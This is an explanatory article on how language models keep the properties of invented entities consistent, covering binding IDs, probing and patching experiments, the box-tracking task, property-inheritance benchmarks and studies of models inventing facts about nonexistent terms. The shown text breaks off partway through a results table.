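# How language models keep the properties of newly introduced entities consistent

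## What does a model need in order to keep an invented entity consistent?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, its training data, and it can answer questions about Napoleon or Norway because that data contains so much about them. But stories and everyday requests often introduce a *novel entity*, which is a person, object, place or kind that does not appear in the training data, so the model learned no facts about it. To write about a novel entity without contradiction, the model can use only the *context*, which is all the text it can read when it produces the next piece, including what it has already written.

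Take this passage:

> Mirel carries a blue lantern and Tovan carries a red one. At the ferry they trade lanterns. Mirel's lantern is now

The next word should be "red", and the model must do four things to predict it. It must register that the text has introduced two people and two lanterns. It must attach blue to the lantern Mirel carries and red to the one Tovan carries, which researchers call *binding*. It must retrieve a colour when the last sentence mentions Mirel's lantern. And it must update who has which lantern because of the trade. Keeping an entity's properties correct while the text changes them is called *entity tracking*.

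These jobs can fail separately. The output alone rarely shows which one failed, which is one reason to examine the model's internals. For example, a model that missed the trade would write "blue", but a model that had lost the binding and was choosing at random between the two colours in the passage would also write "blue" half the time.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, divide the task slightly differently, using a recipe as their example. A reader must recognise that "a bowl" introduces something new while "the final batter" does not, see that "a light batter" and "the final batter" refer to the same thing, and follow what happens to the eggs. The second ability, coreference resolution, also matters in the lantern passage, where "one" refers to a lantern and "they" to the pair.

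### Why the weights cannot supply the answer

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model knows about Norway, for example, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. No training text paired Mirel with a blue lantern, so the weights contain no such fact. Using a familiar name would not help either. If the passage were rewritten so that Mirel starts with the red lantern and Tovan with the blue one, the same weights would have to produce "blue" where they produced "red" before. The difference must therefore come from the temporary numbers that the model computes from the prompt.

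The weights still supply the meanings of "lantern" and "trade", and the general procedure, whatever it is, for attaching a property to a name. Kim and Schuster point out that a model may also have learned from its training data that eggs often end up in bowls. It could then answer a question about eggs and bowls correctly from that association, without tracking the eggs at all, so experiments in this field favour arbitrary pairings.

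### How a transformer carries information forward

These models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. "Lantern" may well be a single token, while an unusual name like "Mirel" will probably take several. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents little more than the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, 64 of them in one mid-sized model that later sections discuss. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

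Each layer contains components that work on one position at a time and others, the *attention heads*, that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream. The *query* encodes what kind of information to copy to the current position, the *key* encodes what a position should be matched on, and the *value* is the content the head copies if the query and key match. The head measures the match by the dot product of query and key, and gives each earlier position a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the query vector. The weights are scaled to sum to one, and the head passes the weighted sum of the values into the residual stream at the current position. In the lantern passage, a head at the last token might compute a query that matches positions containing information that identifies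 Mirel, and copy a colour from there. This requires an earlier layer to have already put the identifying information at those positions.

After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token. The chosen token is added to the context, and the model computes the one after it.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the example that in "Tim loves tea", no attention head can copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". Likewise, the vectors at the first "Mirel" never contain the colour blue, because the model computes them without access to the rest of the sentence. The model can combine the name and colour only at "blue" or a later position.

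The rule restricts updating more severely, because a transformer cannot revise the vectors at earlier positions. A person keeping notes on the story could cross out "blue" beside Mirel's name when the trade happens. A transformer can instead write something at a later position that overrides the earlier vectors, or leave everything as it is and work out the net result when a question arrives. The architecture does not determine which of these a trained model will do.

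### Discourse referents

In *Discourse Referents* (1969), the linguist Karttunen imagined a device that reads a text and stores its content so that it can answer questions about it. He granted that the device was not yet practical, but argued that it would have to build a file with a record for every individual in the text, add to each record whatever the text supplies about that individual, and recognise when a new individual appears.

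Proper names make it easy to tell when a new record is needed. A name needs one only if it has not occurred before; otherwise it refers to an entity that already has a record. Indefinite phrases are harder because they don't always introduce an entity. "Bill has a car" can be followed by "It is black", but "Bill doesn't have a car" cannot, because there is no car for "it" to refer to. In Karttunen's definition, an indefinite phrase establishes a *discourse referent* exactly when it allows a later pronoun or definite phrase to refer to the same thing. That thing need not exist in the real world, so the definition applies to unicorns as well as cars.

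Negation is only one of the complications he worked through. If John managed to find an apartment, the next sentence can describe its balcony. If John wants to catch a fish, there is no fish yet to describe. If John did not fail to find an answer, the two negatives cancel and there is an answer. If Bill claims to have seen a lion, the lion belongs in the record of the world according to Bill, which may differ from the speaker's. So if Mirel merely hopes to buy a lantern in a story, there is no lantern yet whose colour a reader could ask about. Registering entities therefore requires understanding sentences, because spotting unfamiliar nouns is not enough.

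In the early 1980s Irene Heim and Hans Kamp independently built formal theories of meaning on this picture. Heim took up the image of file cards, which Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, traces to a tool of historical research: each card collects results on one topic and refers across to related cards. On her account an indefinite phrase starts a new card and a definite phrase updates an old one. (Fraurud (1990) questioned whether definiteness plays so decisive a part when people actually read.)

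In Kamp's version, Discourse Representation Theory, the hearer builds the file as a structure with two parts, a set of discourse referents and a set of conditions on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) works through the example "A farmer chased a donkey". The sentence introduces the referents x and y, with the conditions farmer(x), donkey(y) and chased(x, y). When "He caught it" follows, the pronouns introduce two more referents, v and w, which need antecedents. The hearer sets v = x and w = y, and adds the condition caught(x, y).

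The lantern passage needs four referents, two for the people and two for the lanterns. Its conditions include carries(m, a) and blue(a) for Mirel, and carries(t, b) and red(b) for Tovan. When the two trade lanterns, simply adding carries(m, b) and carries(t, a) would leave each of them holding both. The conditions need times attached, so that the older ones hold before the ferry and the newer ones after it. Kamp designed his theory to deal with tense as well as pronouns.

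These requirements describe what a competent reader has to keep track of, but they don't explain how a language model could do so using only numbers.

### The binding problem

Cognitive scientists met the same difficulty when they asked how a mechanism could represent a scene. People can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. They don't perceive either scene as what *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) calls "a soup of reddish blue circular squareness". But a network with one unit for each feature (red, blue, square and circle) couldn't distinguish the scenes, because both would switch on all four units. It would register which features were present but not which color belonged to which shape.

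Human vision seems to have the same problem. In 1980 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that people register features such as colour and shape automatically and in parallel, but need attention to join them into objects. Evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Treisman and a colleague flashed coloured shapes and numbers at people for a fifth of a second. Some viewers reported objects that were not there, such as a small green triangle where the display had a small green circle. A model that gives Mirel the red lantern before any trade makes the same kind of error, because the name and the colour are both in the text and only the pairing is wrong.

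*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) used a related point against neural networks as theories of the mind. It compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes symbols on a tape. The expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", and a single rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P applies to it because of its shape. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, even though its label does. By the same reasoning, a node for "Mirel carries the blue lantern" would contain neither Mirel nor blue, and the network would need another node for every other combination of person and colour. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system. They objected that the networks of the time relied only on causal links between nodes and had no representations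 with parts that a rule could act on.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began as a reply. He traced the trouble to "the elementary operation of binding a value to a variable" and gave a construction that performs it with vectors. Represent the variable by a vector of n numbers and the value by a vector of m numbers, and bind them by forming the grid of all n × m products. Then add up the grids for all the pairs. For a minimal case, let Mirel be (1, 0) and Tovan (0, 1), and let blue be (1, 0) and red (0, 1). Before the trade the sum of the two grids is:

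| | blue | red |
|---|---|---|
| Mirel | 1 | 0 |
| Tovan | 0 | 1 |

After the trade, the ones are on the other diagonal. The two situations, which a bare list of active features would confuse, now have different representations, and multiplying the grid by Mirel's vector returns her row, which is the vector for her colour. The method also works when both kinds of vector are patterns spread over many units. Smolensky showed that the parts can be recovered with complete accuracy as long as the structure does not saturate the network's capacity. Past that point, the representation degrades gradually. The construction answers the objection in principle by showing that a network's state can have recoverable parts, but it does not show that a network trained on text will settle on this scheme.

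A transformer keeps a separate vector at every token, so it doesn't have to store everything about the entities in a single vector. Bogdan and Lindsey describe the simplest way to use these vectors. In "The square is red. The circle is blue", the vector at "red" could also encode "square", so that a later query for "square" finds that position and retrieves the colour. Alternatively, "square" and "red" could both carry an abstract tag meaning "first entity", which researchers call a *binding ID*. Both schemes retrieve the square's colour equally well, so telling which one a model uses requires access to its vectors.

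### Probes and interchange interventions

Two methods provide most of the evidence about those vectors. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a vector. For example, an experimenter could run a model on several thousand variants of the lantern passage, with different names and colours, and save the vector at the last token of each. The experimenter would then train a linear classifier on most of these vectors. For each possible colour, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and it predicts the colour with the highest sum. If it correctly predicts Mirel's current colour on passages it was not trained on, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form.

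High overall accuracy can come mostly from easy cases. Kim and Schuster re-examined a 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a probe read the contents of seven beakers from a model's vectors after a series of instructions to pour, mix or drain. The probe identified 75 to 76 per cent of beaker states correctly. But in 62.7 per cent of the cases the beaker still held its original contents, and in another 24.9 per cent it had ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker". The probe scored 86.8 per cent on these easy cases together, but only 3.1 per cent on the remaining 12.4 per cent of cases, which were the only ones that tested tracking.

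Later experimenters guard against this. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train one probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box the object is in or that it is "not present". Most of the objects are absent from any given text, so a probe could score well by always predicting "not present". They therefore report separate scores for the objects the text mentions.

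The experimenter adds the classifier to read the model's vectors, so even a valid score for finding a colour in a vector does not show that any later layer of the model uses that information. Bogdan and Lindsey found a clear example in a list of characters. Their probe could read one character's trait from the vectors on the *next* character's description, but the model did not use that copy to answer which character had the trait.

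Showing that a model uses the information in a vector requires changing the vector and observing the output. An *interchange intervention*, also called patching, does this with two runs of the same model. In the original text, which leaves out the trade, Mirel has the blue lantern and Tovan has the red one, and the last words are "Mirel's lantern is". The other text is identical except that the colours are swapped. The experimenter runs the model on the original text but, at a chosen layer, replaces the vector at the last token with the one from the other run. If the model then writes "red" instead of "blue", the transplanted vector carried something that determines the answer. Repeating this layer by layer shows where that information arrives. The experimenter can also replace less than a whole vector, such as the output of a single attention head, to identify a *circuit*, a set of components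 that together produce the behaviour.

A null result needs more care. At a middle layer the vector might carry "the colour of whoever came first", which is the same instruction in both runs, and the transplant would then change nothing although the vector matters a great deal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues deal with this by choosing pairs of texts in which each hypothesis predicts a different word. A lantern version of their design could look like this:

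| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Question | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Mirel, blue | Tovan, red | Oska, green | Oska's lantern? | green |
| Other text | Tovan, yellow | Mirel, white | Oska, grey | Mirel's lantern? | white |

The experiment replaces the last token's vector at one layer of the original run with the vector from the other run. If the model now writes "white", the vector already carried the colour itself. If it writes "red", the vector carried a place in the order, the second pair. If it writes "blue", the vector carried the name Mirel, which the model then looked up in the original text. If the answer stays "green", the vector at that layer did not affect the answer. A probe could not have separated these possibilities as clearly, because a good one might have found all three kinds of information in the same vector.

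### The box task

Most experiments on changing properties use a world that Kim and Schuster built for the purpose, which is simpler than Mirel's. It has seven boxes and 100 everyday nouns for objects that could fit inside a box, such as a book or a rock. The text first lists the contents of each box, at most three objects, and then describes up to twelve operations. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes one out, and *move* transfers one from a box to another. The text ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains", which the model must complete.

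In Tang and colleagues' example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. The other four boxes hold one object each and are not relevant to the example.

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
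| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | (empty) | peach, watch, apple | clock |

A question about Box 1 therefore has three correct objects, each from a different sentence, and the sentence about the jar is irrelevant.

The words are all familiar, but the boxes are novel entities because training can't reveal what is in this particular Box 1. Kim and Schuster chose the starting contents and the operations at random so that a model couldn't guess the answers from ordinary associations between words. They also left out any operation that empties a box, because of the problem "drain" caused with the beakers. They ask about every box before the first operation and after each one, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly the objects in the box, in any order.

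The basic task is easier than the scene at the ferry in that its operations name the objects they affect. "They trade lanterns" mentions neither colour, so a reader has to know who held which lantern to work out who has which after the trade. Kim and Schuster wrote two harder variants that are closer to the ferry scene. One adds an instruction to move the contents of a box without listing them. The other has objects that differ only by an adjective, such as a big brain and a small brain, and drops the adjective whenever the box holds only one of the two. A reader who has lost track of Box 1 then can't tell which brain "the brain in Box 1" refers to.

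## What changes when the model has never seen the name before?

The objects in the box task are familiar, and only their locations are new. Stories also introduce names and kinds that occur nowhere in the training data. Even these bring associations with them, because the tokens that make up a name like "Mirel" also occur in other words. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses made-up places with names like Wugsville and Blicketland, and events with names like Wugfest. Readers can guess that Wugsville is a town without a definition. The paper concedes that such words are not strictly new to a model, because it already has the pieces in its vocabulary.

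Personal names can also hint at gender and nationality. A surname ending in -ova suggests a Slavic woman, and a model has probably learned that pattern from text. None of the experiments below compares invented names that suggest different genders or nationalities, so they don't measure how strongly such hints affect a model.

Suppose a story contains the sentences "A wug is a bird. The wug in the garden is blue." The colour is a *stated* property. Feathers are an *inherited* property, because the story never mentions them but a wug probably has them, as birds do. If the model adds that the wug is small and round, it is *guessing* from associations, which it might have because "wug" is a well-known nonce word (a word invented for an experiment) that Jean Berko introduced in a 1958 study of how children learn English. An inherited property should hold unless the story makes an exception, but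 a guessed one has no support, and the next paragraph may contradict it.

### Inheriting a property from a category

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested property inheritance in 22 language models. One of its texts reads "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", and its partner replaces the robin with a penguin. A model was correct if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after the robin than after the penguin, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models averaged 68.9 per cent. They scored 67.1 per cent on plain sentences about robins and penguins, so introducing the wug did not lower their accuracy. When the experimenters substituted randomly generated words for the nonce words, the models kept the same preference about 80 per cent of the time, so the choice of word mattered little.

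But a model can pass this test without connecting the wug to the robin, because the word "robin" makes "fly" more likely wherever it appears. A harder version therefore adds a second creature, a dax, which is a penguin. Both texts now mention both birds, and the model has to give "can fly" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax". Accuracy fell to 59.2 per cent when the penguin sentence came first and to 47.2 per cent when it came between the robin sentence and the conclusion. A model that tends to give the property to whichever creature was introduced last would do better in the first arrangement and worse in the second. Averaging the two roughly cancels that tendency and leaves 53.2 per cent, barely better than guessing.

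The habit was strongest in the larger models that write text from left to right. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored as much as 26.2 points below chance when the penguin came second, and the largest GPT-3 model also fell below chance on a smaller set of items. These models are old, but the test design still matters, because success with a single wug is weak evidence that a model can keep a wug and a dax apart.

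### Category membership or similarity?

A model that answers correctly about a wug might be reasoning from the wug's category, or it might only be relying on the similarity between two things. The same question arises for people. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman reported that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that robins and penguins are both birds.

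To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used familiar kinds and made up the property instead. They asked four models with two to nine billion parameters questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with a true member, and the rest matched it with a non-member that was either similar (a bee, for birds) or dissimilar (a cabinet).

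The models' answers agreed with category membership in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, as measured from people's odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68. Membership mostly determined the answer, while similarity shifted the models' confidence. The models still tended to answer "yes" for dissimilar members and seldom did so for similar non-members.

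Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for where a model represents "B is a kind of A". They used distributed alignment search, a refined interchange intervention that learns a rotation of the vector's coordinates and then swaps only some of the rotated coordinates between two runs. In the middle layers, around the last token of the second noun, the swap changed the answer as predicted in 80 to 85 per cent of test cases. The figure dropped to between 63 and 67 per cent on pairs where membership and similarity pointed in opposite directions, so the swapped part of the vector evidently carried both kinds of information. If the same holds for invented kinds, a model told that "A wug is a bird" will not apply every bird property to wugs equally strongly. A wug that swims and cannot fly would inherit less than one that resembles a robin.

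### When a later statement blocks the property

Penguins are birds that don't fly, and a story can make similar exceptions for its own creatures. Conclusions that hold only until an exception turns up are called *defeasible*. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, wrote a program that generates conversations about nonsense categories, reveals one fact at a time and repeats the same question after each. A small example in this style, using some of their invented names, could run as follows:

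| New information | Do Kitylus rust? |
|---|---|
| Tools rust. Deraws are a kind of tool, and Kitylus are a kind of Deraw. | yes |
| Deraws do not rust. | no |
| Kitylus do rust. | yes |
| Atools, another kind of tool, do not rust. | yes |

The program finds the correct answer by following the categories upwards from the Kitylu. A statement about a narrower category overrides one about a broader category that contains it. If statements about two categories conflict and neither category contains the other, the answer is "unknown". Atools don't affect the answer because they are on a separate branch.

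GPT-5.1 scored 93 to 97 per cent on the easy inheritance questions and 70 to 81 per cent on larger hierarchies. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73 to 86 per cent on the easy questions but only 36 to 54 per cent on the larger hierarchies. Some models also wrongly changed their answers when given facts about irrelevant branches. Llama 3.1 8B did so after 36 per cent of these facts, and GPT-5.1 after fewer than 1 per cent.

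Models were worse at blocking a property than at confirming it. Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. On inheritance questions, the gap was 25 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 30 for Qwen3-32B. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, its gap shrank to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. In a related task with chains of general rules, such as "red objects are generally cubic", GPT-5.1 correctly gave up its "yes" only 3.5 per cent of the time. Its earlier answer was still in the context, so some of these failures may be simple repetition.

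In the rule task, the models also had to label each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or neither. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts correctly but answered the main question correctly after only 20 per cent of them. It seems to have recognised the exceptions but failed to act on them, though changing the order of the questions casts doubt on this interpretation, at least for other models. When the labelling question came first, Gemma 4 31B's labelling accuracy dropped from 97 to 26 per cent, so its higher accuracy had depended on answering the main question first.

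### Properties that hang on one small word

Sometimes a text implies that an entity has a property without stating it. Brubaker and colleagues based their test on connectives, the words that relate one clause to another. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables, since that explains the preference. A reader can conclude the same from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", because "although" signals that the speaker prefers wugs despite hating leafy vegetables.

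The study tested 17 models with at most 14 billion parameters on 740 such sentences, each combined with 12 wordings of the question. Guessing would again score 50 per cent. With causal connectives like "because", 13 models beat chance by at least five points, but only one exceeded 75 per cent. With "although" and similar connectives, every model performed at chance, including the best model overall, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. But that model scored 82 per cent on sentences like "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice", which make daxes a kind of wug.

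A few models did well on sentences about which of two events came first, but these scores should be interpreted with care. With connectives such as "afterwards", the earlier event is nearly always named first, so a rule that always picks the first event named would score 92.5 per cent on that group of sentences.

Accuracy rose when the experimenters replaced the wugs and daxes with real things, such as mangoes and kale. Larger models also did better than smaller ones on these sentences, while size had made no clear difference with the invented words. A model can classify mangoes as fruit without using the sentence, so results on ordinary examples overstate how much it relies on the connective. The largest current models might do better with "although", but this experiment did not test that.

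### When the context and prior knowledge disagree

The model's knowledge of mangoes helped because it agreed with the sentence. Fiction often contradicts what a model has learned, and the conflict can start with the name. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers generated pictures of 30 familiar objects, 30 hybrids (such as a boar crossed with a toaster) and 30 objects unlike anything real, and gave each one an invented label, such as "blomwich" for an ordinary chair.

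Each model saw a picture of an object with its new label, among four other captioned pictures. It then saw an altered version of the object and filled in the caption. All five models used the new label least for familiar objects and most for wholly novel ones, with hybrids in between. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use the ordinary names. Children also tend to resist a second name for something they can already name. In the models, though, part of the effect may come from the task, which asked for the reference that best described the picture. "Chair" is a reasonable answer even for a chair that has been labelled "blomwich".

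The experiment also tested how much an object could change before its new label stopped applying. The experimenters deformed objects, removed parts or changed textures in up to 20 steps, and asked the models whether the label still applied, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty people answered the same question for a sample of the pictures. People and models largely agreed on which changes mattered most, namely those to an object's parts and shape. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, human ratings had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

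Some of the models' readiness to accept new labels seems to come from a general tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it rated the shared label 6 out of 7 in 30 per cent of cases. An invented entity has an advantage over a renamed familiar one because no established name competes with the new label, but the model may apply that label to things it was never meant to cover.

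### Features for known and unknown entities

Models also form an internal estimate of whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that approximates a model's vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength on the current token (zero for most directions), and b is a constant vector. People who study model internals call a direction a *feature* when it corresponds to something recognisable.

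One experiment tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. The experiment then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and kept the features that best separated the two groups across all four types. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while another was active on the real Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

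To test whether the model uses these features, researchers added multiples of a feature's direction to the residual stream. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The features also changed what the model retrieved. Certain attention heads normally copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the question, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name. The interventions were strong, with added vectors around twice as long as the vector they modified, but the researchers also tested random directions of the same size for comparison.

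Anthropic's circuit studies offer similar evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of simple circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the extent of the model's knowledge. The method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that "known entity" circuits override that default, sometimes wrongly.

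All these questions asked for facts from training, but an entity the model never saw in training may still be fully described in the context. When the lantern passage mentions Mirel, an active unknown-entity feature would correctly indicate that the weights hold no facts about her, but it should not stop the model from answering "blue". There is reason to expect that it often won't, because the vectors at Mirel's first mention never contain the colour, so the model must get it from somewhere else. Less attention to that mention might then do little harm, unless the model needs it to identify her. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues did not test described entities. A direct test would be to strengthen the feature on "Mirel" in the lantern passage and check whether the model still gives the right colour.

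The model also has to detect when the context lacks the answer, such as when someone asks about the colour of Mirel's hat. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models, using questions with no definite answer, reading passages that left some questions open, and problems with a supporting document missing. Just before the model's first word, they subtracted the score of the best token for starting an abstention from the score of the best token for starting an answer. The difference was zero or higher, which favours answering, for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average. Components in earlier layers tended to push towards an answer, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the effect. A model can therefore name a colour even when it contains a signal that the passage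 doesn't mention a hat.

### Treating an invented term as real

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured how often models supply facts about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another language model judged whether each response abstained. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not, for a sample of the invented terms:

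| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 27 |

Models did much better when the question left open whether something existed than when it assumed that it did. For example, when Gemma 3 12B was asked where the nonexistent Delta Air train crash happened, it answered North Tarrytown, New York. Larger models did not reliably do better, as the two Llama models show. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low score can be misleading.

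The figures for meaning probably overstate the problem. A doctor could work out a sensible meaning for one of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", because levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin. The location of a train crash that never happened can't be worked out this way.

Whether an invented detail is an error also depends on the request. If a user asks for a short story about the Delta Air train crash, the model has to choose a location. Once it has written "North Tarrytown", that is a stated property of the crash, and the rest of the story has to stay consistent with it.

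## How is a property attached to the right entity?

When a text says that Mirel's lantern is blue and Tovan's is red, the model needs some record of which colour goes with which person. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that this record is a binding ID, a tag shared by the person and the colour. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant puts the same number on a coat and its owner's ticket, without writing the owner's name on the coat.

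For the lantern passage, their account has four steps:

1. As it reads each pair, the model selects a tag that doesn't depend on the particular name or colour. Call it tag 1 for the first pair and tag 2 for the second.
2. The model stores the name together with the tag in the vectors at the name.
3. It stores the colour together with the same tag in the vectors at the colour.
4. When a question mentions Mirel, the model retrieves the colour whose tag matches hers.

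Feng and Steinhardt write the stored vectors as functions of two inputs. Γ_E(e, k) is what the model stores for entity e with tag k, and Γ_A(a, k) is what it stores for property a with tag k (the A stands for attribute). When the model reads the lantern passage, it stores Γ_E(Mirel, 1), Γ_A(blue, 1), Γ_E(Tovan, 2) and Γ_A(red, 2). Feng and Steinhardt also claim that these vectors contain nothing else that affects the answer.

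Tags suit a transformer because information flows only forward through the text. The vector at "Mirel" can't contain a colour mentioned later, but it can contain a tag, as long as the model can choose the tag from the earlier text alone.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA 30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model is asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall Thailand's capital. The names and countries were familiar, but the pairings were random.

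### Replacing and moving stored vectors

On this account, an experimenter should be able to move a property's vectors from one text to another, which Feng and Steinhardt call *factorizability*. Suppose a second text says that Oska carries a green lantern and Brin a white one. The experimenter replaces the vectors at "blue" in the original text with those at "green", at every layer. If the vectors at "green" contain only "green" and tag 1, the model should answer that Mirel's lantern is green. If they contained Oska's name, the model would no longer find a colour marked as Mirel's when asked about her lantern.

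LLaMA behaved as the tags predict. After the replacement, the model answered with the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. When the experimenters replaced both the name and the country in the first pair, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about the person they had removed, it gave the possible answers roughly equal probability.

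They left every other stored vector unchanged, including those at later words, so the change could affect the answer only through the replaced vectors. They also found that the token just after a name carries some of the binding information, so they always replaced the vectors at both the name and that token.

The account's other prediction is *position independence*, which means that moving the colour should not change the answer. The answer should change if the model connects blue with Mirel simply because "blue" comes soon after "Mirel". Feng and Steinhardt could test this because each attention head in these models rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before taking their dot product. Changing the angle makes a stored vector appear to be somewhere else in the text without changing the vector itself.

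They moved the two names one token at a time until the names had traded places, then did the same with the two countries. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries shifted the probabilities slightly, but the model kept the original pairings. Similarly, swapping the positions of the vectors for "blue" and "red" in the lantern passage should leave Mirel with the blue lantern.

The small shift favoured whichever country appeared later, no matter whom the question was about, so Feng and Steinhardt treated it as a general bias towards recent text. When scoring accuracy, they corrected for this bias by subtracting each country's typical score at its position in the text, measured over many texts and questions. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't itself link countries to the right people.

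### Adding a tag to a vector

These results show that a stored vector combines content with a tag, but not how. The simplest possibility is addition:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

f is the content vector and b is the tag vector. Each tag has one version for entities and another for properties. Smolensky's single grid needed multiplication to keep the pairs apart, but addition is enough when each token has its own vector.

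An experimenter can't observe a tag vector on its own, but can estimate the difference between two tags. If the same colour appeared once with tag 2 and once with tag 1, subtracting the vectors would cancel the colour:

Δ_A = Γ_A(a, 2) − Γ_A(a, 1) = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging the vectors at each property over 500 samples, then subtracting the first property's average from the second's. The properties in both places come from the same list, so their contents average out and mainly the tags remain.

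As an invented example, suppose the content of blue is (4, 0, 0) and that of red is (0, 4, 0), while tag 1 is (0, 0, 1) and tag 2 is (0, 0, 3). If each colour comes first in half of the texts, the average vector is (2, 2, 1) in first place and (2, 2, 3) in second place, a difference of (0, 0, 2). Adding this difference to the vector for blue with tag 1, (4, 0, 1), changes only the tag and gives (4, 0, 3), the vector for blue with tag 2.

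### Swapping only the tags

This makes a sharper experiment possible. To exchange the colours' tags in the lantern passage, the experimenter adds Δ_A to the vector at "blue" and subtracts it from the vector at "red". The words stay the same and so do their positions. The table shows the tag at each word and the answer that the account predicts:

| Change | Mirel | blue | Tovan | red | Mirel's lantern? |
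|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | blue |
| Colours trade apparent positions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | blue |
| Colours trade tags | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | red |
| Names trade tags | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | red |
| Colours and names both trade tags | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | blue |

Feng and Steinhardt ran the tag swaps on the capital-city texts. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which LLaMA 30B still gave the original answer. The last two columns show the results for vectors of the same length that pointed in random directions.

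| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 | | |
| Countries | 0 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
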